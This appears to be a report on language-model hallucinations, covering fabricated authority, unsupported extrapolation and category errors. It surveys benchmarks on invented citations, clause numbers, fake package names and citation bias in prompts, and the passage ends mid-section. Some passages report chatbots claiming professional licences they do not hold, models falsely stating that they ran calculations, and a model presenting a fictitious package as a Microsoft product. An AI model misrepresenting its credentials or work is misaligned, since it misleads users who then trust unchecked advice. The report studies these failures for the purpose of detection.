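# Hallucination types in language models: fabricated authority, unsupported extrapolation and category errors

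## What a hallucination is and how the three kinds differ

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next words. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers read smoothly whether or not they are true, and some contain unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In this report, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

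The three kinds of hallucination differ in what is wrong with the answer. In fabricated authority, the model relies on a source that doesn't exist, such as when it certifies a product against a safety standard that nobody published. In unsupported extrapolation, it goes further than its evidence allows, such as when it projects five years of sales growth to 2060 without a caveat. In a category error, it gives something a property that thing can't have, such as when it reports the viscosity, or resistance to flow, of a list of sales deals. Each kind needs a different check, because searching a standards catalogue can expose the invented standard but can't catch the viscosity error.

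### Measured against a text or against the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's use of the word to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarization then applied it to summaries that contained anything the source article did not support, even if it was true.

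The division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations came out of that work. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the agency rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the text cannot confirm. In an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a news item mentions a Dr. Kim who has published a paper on quantum computing, and the summary calls this person "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The nationality may be right, but the item doesn't mention it.

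The other common division is between faithfulness and factuality. A statement is unfaithful if it departs from the source or the instructions, and unfactual if it is false of the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. The answer is factual but unfaithful, because it contradicts the passage. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out the reverse case in *Mycelium*, where a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake.

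Liu and colleagues conclude that one must decide what an answer has to agree with before counting hallucinations. Their definition uses a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true; a view, which fixes how much of that world is available to the model; and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An evaluator breaks the output *y* into claims and labels each true, false or unknown under *W* and *P*. The output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false. The answer about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the policy gives the passage precedence over the real world, but not if it does the reverse.

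One of Liu and colleagues' worked examples shows how narrow their definition is. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The answer names a capital, "Freedstadt", and gives the country two million inhabitants. They mark the capital as false and the population as unknown, so an answer that gave only the population would not count as a hallucination. It would count under the wider definition above, which also includes unsupported statements. The difference matters for forecasts because nobody can yet show that a sales figure for 2060 is false, so a definition limited to demonstrable falsehoods would exclude nearly every reckless projection.

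Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead define hallucination relative to the model's own training data. On their account, an answer that agrees with that data is not a hallucination, even if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues list the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as a hallucination that models pick up from a misconception repeated in their training text, while Bang and colleagues would call it only a failure of factuality. Their distinction helps a developer decide whether to repair the data or the model. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data (Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in), and the reader is left with the same false belief about Edison under either definition.

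### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry a hallucination is a vivid perception without any outside stimulus, but a language model that writes text perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews objections to the term, including the argument by Hicks and colleagues that it suggests misperception, whereas the model is indifferent to truth. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten prefers "shameless guesses". According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace.net blog, his reason is that training rewards correct answers and does not penalise incorrect ones. The post also suggests that "hallucination" suits the companies that sell the models, because people are responsible for their guesses but not usually for their hallucinations.

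Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about the term. Several argued for "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient reports with no intention to deceive. One reader replied that patients confabulate to cover a hole in the self, a need that no AI has, and preferred to call the errors lies. Another kept "hallucination", arguing that lying requires knowledge and agency. Each proposal assumes a theory of what happens inside the model, and these theories are harder to test than the model's statements, which is a fair reason to keep the familiar word and define it by the output alone.

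Disagreement over what to count as a hallucination does more harm than disagreement over the name. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that the field should keep hallucination and uncertainty separate, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

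Kim and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, excluding replies such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe". They call a confident error a semantic illusion if any paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting gets the model to answer correctly without adding information. The name comes from a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If none of these changes works, they call the error a confabulation, a narrower meaning of that word than Alexander's readers had in mind. Their test concerns whether the model can produce the right answer at all, which is a separate question from which of the three kinds defined below an error belongs to. An invented certificate, for example, might be either a semantic illusion or a confabulation.

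Belikova and Rykov conclude that a published score describes both a detection method and the benchmark that tested it. Readers can compare scores from two benchmarks only if the benchmarks' labels, units of annotation and examples are similar enough, and often they are not.

Some researchers also distinguish hallucination from plain error. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, do this for computer code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it depends on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and one correction fixes it. A program that imports a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because no debugging helps until somebody replaces the import. The line is less sharp in ordinary prose, since a wrong date is also a false statement that the model presents as fact. But asking what a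 repair would have to replace still separates the three kinds of hallucination.

### Three kinds and three questions

Fabricated authority is a hallucination in which a model backs a claim by citing a standard, certificate, institution, licence or source that does not exist or does not support the claim. Correcting it requires removing the citation or finding a real one. The claim itself may be true.

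Unsupported extrapolation means stating as fact a conclusion that goes beyond the range, population or physical conditions its evidence covers. The evidence itself may be genuine. The fix is to gather more evidence or narrow the conclusion to what the existing evidence supports.

A category error applies to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have. Neither a better source nor more data will mend it, and the property itself has to go. (Whether such a sentence is false or merely meaningless is an old question in philosophy.)

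These definitions turn into questions that a reader can put to a suspect sentence, in this order:

1. Does the cited authority exist, and does it say what the sentence attributes to it?
2. Does the evidence reach as far as the conclusion?
3. Can a thing of this kind have this property at all?

Suppose a manager asks an assistant how a sales team is developing, and the answer contains this sentence, invented as an example: "Under certificate TT-2210 of the European Trust Metrology Board, the team's measured trust temperature of 36.4 °C will reach 41 °C by 2040."

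The sentence contains fabricated authority, because a search finds neither the board nor the certificate. Without the certificate, there is still a forecast for 2040. Even if the company has four years of staff surveys about trust, they cannot establish a value for 2040, when many of today's staff will have left, so the forecast is an unsupported extrapolation. Without the forecast, the remaining claim is "the team's trust temperature is 36.4 °C". This is a category error, because trust between colleagues has no temperature.

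The checks run from the quickest to the one that takes the most thought, and the later ones still matter when an earlier one fails. A reader who stopped at the missing certificate might ask the assistant for a genuine one, and would then have a real source for a claim that makes no sense. No evidence can bear on a quantity that does not exist, so calling the forecast an unsupported extrapolation assumes that it is based on something real, such as a survey score.

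Real cases are often less clear-cut. A company might publish a questionnaire, score it from 0 to 100 and call the result its "trust temperature". The phrase is then a label for a score, and an answer contains a category error only if it gives the score in degrees Celsius or describes it as heat.

Whether a sentence is fabricated authority or unsupported extrapolation depends on what it attributes to its source. For example, if a drug was tested in a trial of adults, "The trial showed that the drug is safe for children" is fabricated authority because it misreports the trial, even though the trial exists. "The trial showed that the drug is safe for adults, so it is safe for children" is unsupported extrapolation because it reports the trial correctly but draws a conclusion that the trial doesn't support.

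The claim that a gas is at −300 °C is an unsupported extrapolation rather than a category error. Gases do have temperatures, and a model could arrive at this one by extending a cooling trend in a straight line past absolute zero, the physical limit at about −273 °C.

A sentence can also be false without belonging to any of the three kinds, which are not meant to cover every hallucination. Huang and colleagues quote an answer that wrongly credits Edison with the first practical telephone. The answer cites no one, doesn't extrapolate, and credits Edison with something an inventor could have done.

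### The kinds beside two published taxonomies

Huang and colleagues classify inventions as "factual fabrication", which has two subtypes, unverifiability and overclaim. Their example of unverifiability is a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Their example of overclaim is a claim that the tower's construction is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer classification of eleven types, built for training automatic detectors.

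| Kind | Nearest types in Huang and colleagues | Nearest types in Xu and colleagues | What both leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | Unverifiability; factual contradiction | Fabricated entity; fictional attribution | The use of the invention to support another claim |
| Unsupported extrapolation | Overclaim | Factual inference error; baseless information | The distance between evidence and conclusion |
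| Category error | None | None | Properties that a thing cannot have |

The scheme of Huang and colleagues would put an invented certificate in the same category as the Parisian tiger, although the certificate, unlike the tiger, gives the reader a reason to believe the next sentence. Xu and colleagues come closer to capturing this difference because they separate entities that do not exist from invented claims about real ones. Their scheme can therefore distinguish a fictitious institute from a real institute credited with something it never said.

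Extrapolation fits badly in both schemes. Huang and colleagues attribute overclaims to subjective bias, which does not describe a forecast that starts from sound data but runs thirty years too far. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, "baseless information" applies only to tasks where the answer must rely on a supplied text, and "factual inference error" covers errors such as mixed-up periods and reversed causes. Their detector also struggled with factual inference errors, often labelling them as no hallucination. Its F1 score for that type, which combines missed errors with false alarms, was about 27 out of 100. GPT-4o had written most of those test errors on request, so the score is weak evidence of how often models make them unprompted.

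Neither scheme has a class for category errors. One could stretch "fabricated entity" to cover trust temperature, as an invented concept, but not the viscosity of a list of deals, because lists of deals and viscosity both exist and the error is only in combining them.

A better reason to sort falsehoods by kind is that, in a study of programming requests, larger models' advantage over smaller ones depended on the kind. Dasu and colleagues distinguish absolute falsehoods, which contradict truths that hold everywhere and always, from relative ones, which are false now but could become true. The claim that lossless compression can shrink every possible file is an absolute falsehood, while the claim that a nonexistent software package exists is a relative one, because somebody could publish it tomorrow. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of which no program could actually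 satisfy as worded. On theoretical impossibilities, models with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) hallucinated in 84% of cases, and models with at least 80 billion did so in 32%. For plausible but nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 130 of the 138 answers checked.

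Increasing model size therefore helped much more against one kind of falsehood than the other. A nonexistent certificate resembles a nonexistent package, since someone could found the issuing board next year. A viscosity for sales deals is closer to the impossible compressor, though a mathematical proof rules out the compressor and the meaning of the word rules out the viscosity. The three-part division is a working one rather than a standard, and published tests use other labels, so applying a result about packages to certificates requires an argument that the two cases are alike.

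### Errors in the answer and errors in the question

In each kind of hallucination, the model can either produce the falsehood unprompted or build its answer on a false premise in the user's question. A false premise is something untrue or meaningless that a question takes for granted, such as the existence of a capital of Freedonia.

Most of the requests that Dasu and colleagues wrote contain a planted falsehood. One asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Of the 17 models, 16 treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, gave an installation command, a security tip and a set of configuration options it had made up.

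Another answer combines the two origins in a more dangerous way. Asked about @secure-io/sanitize, another fictitious package, for cleaning user input, MiniMax-M3 described it as a Microsoft product. The user had supplied a false name, and the model made it seem trustworthy by adding a fabricated authority. As Dasu and colleagues remark, the invented vendor removes the reader's reason to check the registry. An attacker who had registered the name could then get malicious code into the part of the program that cleans user input.

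A good answer to a false premise is pushback, which means telling the user plainly that the premise is wrong. Abstention (declining to answer or saying one does not know) is often second best and sometimes misleading. For example, the reply "I do not know your team's trust temperature" sounds modest but leaves the manager with the impression that the team has one.

Trap questions measure how often a model accepts a falsehood planted in the question, but they don't directly measure how often it invents one when the question is sound. Dasu and colleagues therefore include some open tasks with no planted name.

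### Training stages and remedies

Developers build a language model in two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus and picks up most of its grammar and general knowledge. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a completion machine, which continues a text but has no tendency to be helpful. Post-training then makes it an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards. Huang and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages. For example, some facts are too rare in the pretraining corpus for the model to retain, and some example answers in post-training require knowledge it lacks.

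Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a smaller and cheaper model, but it can also reduce hallucinations if the teacher's answers contain fewer of them than the student would otherwise produce. Like all training, it changes the student's weights, the parameters that store what the model has learned.

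Scaffolding is whatever developers build around a model without changing its weights: instructions, search, tools, checking steps, other models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) criticizes scaffolding for only filtering or supplementing outputs after the fact. That fairly describes a program that looks up every certificate number in a finished answer, but it fits search less well, because search can give the model the relevant standard before it starts writing. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, draw a related line between mitigation, which corrects or trims an existing output, and prevention, which changes the data or the training beforehand. Distillation is a form of prevention and the certificate lookup is a form of mitigation. Search before writing falls between the two, since it acts before the answer exists but doesn't change the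 model.

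## Invented standards, certifications and sources

Fabricated authority takes four main forms. A model may cite a standard, institution or publication that does not exist. It may cite a real standard but invent a clause, or credit a real source with a claim the source does not make. It may also claim a credential for itself, such as a therapist's licence.

A reader can detect an invented standard by searching a catalogue, but needs the standard's table of contents to detect an invented clause and the relevant passage to detect a misreported source. A reader who knows that professional boards license people, not programs, can reject a chatbot's claim to hold a licence without searching.

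Most of the large studies of these forms count references to scholarly papers, because public databases list most papers and a program can look up millions of titles. One smaller study tests article numbers from two data-protection laws, and these numbers resemble the clause numbers of a standard. None of the studies discussed here reports how often models invent technical standards, certificates or professional licences, so any estimate for those relies on analogy with other forms.

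### A clause number that fits the pattern

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. Its clause 8, "Operation", has four parts: operational planning and control (8.1), AI risk assessment (8.2), AI risk treatment (8.3) and AI system impact assessment (8.4). If an assistant told a compliance officer that "clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires quarterly bias testing" (a sentence invented for this example), it would be citing a clause that does not exist.

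The number 8.5 is a likely continuation after 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, and bias testing is a plausible requirement in a clause about running AI systems. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation from patterns alone, without having retained anything about what the standard requires.

The same regularity hides the error from the reader. The standard and its clause 8 exist, the topic fits, and only the last digit of the subclause number is wrong. ISO's catalogue confirms that a standard exists and which edition is current, but checking the subclause requires the full text, which is behind a paywall.

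The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, lists in its correction log wrong ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in a worked example and in seven rows of a table that links the book to outside standards. The log gives no cause for these errors, so they are not evidence about language models. It also records that the identity and edition of every cited standard were confirmed with its issuer, but that the control numbers taken from Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, could not be verified because only secondary summaries of that standard were accessible.

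An assistant could also cite clause 8.3 for impact assessments, which are covered in clause 8.4. Checking that clause 8.3 exists would not catch this error. Evidence from law suggests that errors of this kind are common.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. Half of the 120 questions concerned the European Union's GDPR, which has 99 articles, and half concerned Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. Alrajeh posed each question in Arabic and in English. The instructions allowed the models to answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

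When asked directly for a GDPR article, the models named the right one in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Saudi law, they named the right article in only 7% to 40% of cases and a wrong one in 60% to 77%. The language of the question made little difference. Alrajeh attributes the gap to how often each law appears in training data. This is plausible, but with only two laws compared, other differences between them could also explain the gap.

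On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. The models also wrongly cited a few articles repeatedly, such as Article 13, on the duty to inform people, which they wrongly cited 12 times. In 15 responses about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, they always cited numbers within the Saudi law's range and never the GDPR's own article number for the right. A reader who knew only that the Saudi law has 43 articles would have had no reason to suspect an error.

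The models' stated confidence was no help either. It averaged 0.91 out of 1 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses.

Some questions asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in its implementing regulations. The models named an article in six of nine responses. Technical standards often come with separate guidance documents, so models could make the same mistake with them. Nine responses are too few to give a reliable rate. Usage limits had cut the whole study from 720 planned responses to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference between the two laws is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the results for single types of trap question are only suggestive.

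### Names for things that do not exist

Two benchmarks plant invented names in their questions to test whether models recognise that the names refer to nothing.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of events, places and creative works. To make a term, they replaced half the words of a real one with other words or with blends of word fragments, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To make an event, they joined a common frame to rarer words from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every name that occurred in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

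The questions were about whether the thing exists, what its name means, or when and where it arose. Jung and Gonen counted every answer that did not abstain as a hallucination. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the answers, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. Their hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Across the six, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model, had a wider gap on a sample of invented terms, with 2.8% on existence and 35% on meaning. On invented events and works, however, it hallucinated in about 29% of cases for both types of question.

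Neither greater size nor specialist training reliably helped. Llama 3 70B explained the meaning of invented terms in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. In medicine, one specialised model did better than its general counterpart and another did worse. Dasu and colleagues had found that larger models did modestly better on nonexistent software packages, so it is still unclear how model size affects hallucination about invented names.

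The rates for the question about meaning may include reasonable guesses, because some of the generated names have an obvious reading. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines a real drug with the medical word for skin inflammation, so a model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has made a reasonable guess. Low rates can also mislead, because the two models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Of 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read by hand, 11 still contained false information about something related.

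None of the 17 sources of names in PhantomBench covers standards or certificates. The invented conferences and competitions are probably the closest match, since their names, like those of certification bodies, combine a subject with a stock phrase.

The other benchmark, from *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* by Münch, Safaei and colleagues, contains 200 invented names for bacterial strains, in four sets of 50. The least convincing set consists of English words, such as "Blue Apple", and another combines a real genus with a made-up species name, as in "Escherichia phantasmus". Scientific names for bacteria follow a strict Latin format, so a fake name in that format looks right for the same reason that clause 8.5 does.

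The researchers asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of each strain as limited, intermediate or extensive. The leading models answered "intermediate" or "extensive" in at most 0.5% of cases, and the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" is also counted, as a partial hallucination, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%. This wider count is strict, because one of the three versions of the question had no option for "no knowledge".

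The leading models' near-perfect scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35% come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Asking a model to rate its knowledge of a name leaves room for doubt that the name is real, whereas asking "What does X mean?" presupposes that it is. By the same reasoning, a manager is more likely to get a fabricated answer by asking what an invented certificate covers than by asking whether it exists.

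### Invented references in published work

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references for invented sources. The references came from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before journals publish it, and on PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers' program searched two scholarly databases for the title of each reference and found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then excluded references to non-academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched for these in Google Scholar and kept only those they could not verify there either.

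An unmatched title may be a mistake or an obscure work rather than an invention, since reference lists contained both long before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess. The rate was steady until late 2022. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

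They estimate from these rates that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data end in August, so the estimate is based on the assumption that the trends continued for the rest of the year. The method is also not precise enough to justify a six-digit figure.

Invented references are more common in the social sciences and computer science, in papers by small teams, and among less experienced authors. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. The inventions usually make up a small share of a paper's references. The share of arXiv papers with some references unmatched, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a few chatbot suggestions unchecked than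 with machines writing whole papers.

Subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports the view that language models cause the excess but doesn't prove it, because careless authors may both rely on chatbots and make more mistakes of their own.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, with good reason. They count a reference as invented only if its title does not exist, so a real title with invented authors passes. The search also tolerates misspellings. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and the audit accepts a title if several papers consistently cite it. An invented paper could therefore count as real if enough authors copy the reference from one another.

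Existing checks remove only some of these references. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also found that when bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their unmatched references remained in the published versions.

Invented references also appear in conference papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an audit of three language-technology conferences, which found them in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. Some organisers now reject such papers outright. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) takes some of its test cases from 647 submissions that the chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected for fabricated references.

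Invented sources have also reached official documents. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about fake citations in a US government report on children's health. They also cite an April 2026 *New York Times* article in which a leading law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. They expect such errors to be more common in legal filings and government reports than in science, because those fields lack comparable citation databases and layers of review. The argument is reasonable, but the audit cannot test it because it covers only scholarly papers.

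### Invented references on request

All 13 models tested in *GhostCite* (2026) invented references when asked for them directly, at rates from 14% to 95%. The rate was higher for more recent publications, rising from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Published papers contain a much smaller share of invented references, presumably because people still choose most references themselves and catch some of the false ones.

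*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of 11 models on life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Two formal standards, ISO 14040 and 14044, set out the procedure for these assessments. Seventeen practitioners reviewed the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. On the tasks that asked for citations, they marked each citation as correct, nonexistent, irrelevant or impossible to access.

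Some models had hallucination rates of up to 40%. The reviewers marked no citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models as invented, but they saw so few that Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the true rate for these models is below roughly 10%. The 40% is also approximate, because the printed formula for the hallucination rate counts correct citations instead of false ones, apparently by mistake. The test did not separate citations of standards from citations of other documents, even though the field is based on standards.

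Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that no model offered citations unless asked. Naser takes this as a sign that the prompt causes the hallucination. That may be true of academic references, but models offer other kinds of authority without being asked. In the programming study by Dasu and colleagues, large models asked for help with code backed up claims about nonexistent features with version numbers, troubleshooting tables and a quotation from a vendor's manual.

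### Real sources with false contents

False citations are easiest to detect when the cited title doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues say that citations of real papers for claims they don't make are more common and harder to find, but their audit does not count them.

Some invented citations include real identification numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a case from 2023, when Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT about a medical topic and received five references with nonexistent titles. The references had identification numbers from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but the numbers belonged to unrelated papers. A program that checked only whether the numbers existed would have accepted all five references.

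*DoGBench* (2026) gives a rough comparison of how often models invent things and how often they misdescribe real ones. It tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on writing user documentation for software. An audit found fabricated content, such as invented commands, in 6.1% of the submissions and false descriptions of real features in 36.6%.

In one submission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software, uses a certain method by default for both installations and upgrades. That is true for new installations, but software first installed with version 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The model explained this correctly later in the same document. The opening statement is an unsupported extrapolation by the definitions used here, because it cites no source and applies a real default too broadly. A reader who checked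 only whether the method exists would miss the error, just as a catalogue search would miss a misquoted clause. If the ratio found in software holds elsewhere, checking only for existence catches the smaller share of errors.

### Credentials that a model claims for itself

In 2025 journalists reported on chatbots that claimed to hold professional licences and gave users invented licence numbers. A licence number has a regular format, so a model can imitate it as easily as a clause number. But the harm is more direct, because a user who believes a licensed therapist is replying may act on advice that no qualified person has reviewed.

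These reports don't show how often it happens. The nearest behaviour that has been measured is falsely claiming to have done work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, which two automated annotators narrowed to ten. Two experts then read those ten alongside the code and its real output, and confirmed that all ten claimed a run that had not taken place.

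Such a claim serves as a credential because readers trust a computed figure more than one a model has just written down. The search relied on particular wordings and would have missed claims phrased differently, so the ten cases show that models do this but not how often.

### What a citation in the prompt does to the answer

So far the authority has mostly appeared in the model's answer. Users also put citations into their questions, and two benchmarks measure the effect.

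In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built FalseCite from about 82,000 false claims on general knowledge and science. Each claim appears alone, with a randomly chosen citation, and with a citation that suits its topic. For example, the topical version of the false claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 begins "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". The table gives the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

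| Model | No citation | Random citation | Topical citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

Citations had the largest effect on the model that made the fewest errors without them. These figures depend on labels from GPT-4.1, though, which had no internet access and was right only 75% of the time on a separate test of hallucination detection. When an answer repeated the false claim that the Golden State Warriors play only in California and credited it to the *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4.1 labelled it correct.

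FalseCite contains only false claims, so it cannot show whether citations also damage answers about true ones. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests this with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal proportions. The prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Three small models answered the full set, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a balanced subset of 15,000.

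Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also increased these errors in six of the seven. Adding a source to a correct statement can therefore make a model's answer worse.

Adding a fabricated citation to false claims affected the models differently. Error rates fell by 7 to 14 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, rose slightly for both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and barely changed for DeepSeek V3.2. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation leads some models to examine a claim more closely and others to accept it. A simpler explanation also fits the three models that improved. The citation may have made them more inclined to reject any claim that followed it, since they also did worse on true claims.

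The results for false claims also conflict with FalseCite, where citations raised GPT-4o-mini's errors by nearly 40 points. The two benchmarks used different models, prompts and judges, so the effect of citations on false claims is still unclear. The effect on true claims is better supported because it was in the same direction for all seven models.

Khurana and colleagues go further and say that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but their tables contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, made errors on 24% of true claims with fabricated citations but on 42% of false claims with no citation. Their judge also gave each answer a single yes-or-no label, so the error rates don't distinguish a model that denied a true fact from one that accepted the fact and then invented details about the cited paper.

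The prestige of the cited journal barely affected error rates, which varied by less than 4 points across four levels, with no steady trend. The wording of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six.

Citations did the least damage to answers about law. Khurana and colleagues suggest this may be because the formal style of legal references makes models require stronger evidence. References to technical standards are just as formal, but no AuthorityBench prompts cite such standards, so the effect of an invented clause number in a question is still unknown.

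## Trends and findings projected beyond their support

An unsupported extrapolation usually starts from genuine evidence, unlike an invented certificate. It takes three main forms: a model may extend a numerical trend past a physical limit, apply a study's result to people the study did not cover, or infer a user's traits from a few remarks. Large benchmarks cover the second and third forms. None of the studies described here tests the first, so this section uses a worked example.

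### Forecasts and assertions

Suppose a company sold €10 million of goods in 2026, after five years of growth at 8% a year. An assistant could describe the outlook in either of these sentences:

- "If sales keep growing by 8% a year, they will reach about €137 million in 2060."
- "Sales will reach about €137 million in 2060."

The first sentence is arithmetic, since €10 million growing at 8% a year for 34 years comes to about €137 million. It stays true even if the company closes in 2035, because it doesn't claim that the growth will last. The second sentence does claim that the growth will last, and five years of figures cannot support a claim about the next 34. It is an unsupported extrapolation when the model writes it, even if sales in 2060 happen to be €137 million. By the same reasoning, a forecast with stated assumptions can turn out wrong without having been a hallucination.

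The assumption behind a projection has to be specific enough for a reader to test. A reader can check "if growth stays at 8%" against next year's accounts, but "barring unforeseen events" can excuse any outcome. A hedge such as "sales may reach €137 million" is less useful than a stated assumption because it lowers the confidence without showing what the figure depends on. If the model has good evidence that the assumption is impossible, stating it is not enough, because the reader will think it could hold.

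A sentence's tone is a poor guide to whether it states a recalled fact, an inference or an extrapolation. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that models express all three with the same fluency because they learned from text in which people seldom mark the difference. Their argument is conceptual, and they concede that the evidence for measurable warning signs inside models is still weak. They also make the stronger claim that models do not represent these differences at all, which fits poorly with some of the results on user profiles below.

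### A trend that meets a physical limit

Landauer's bound is the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

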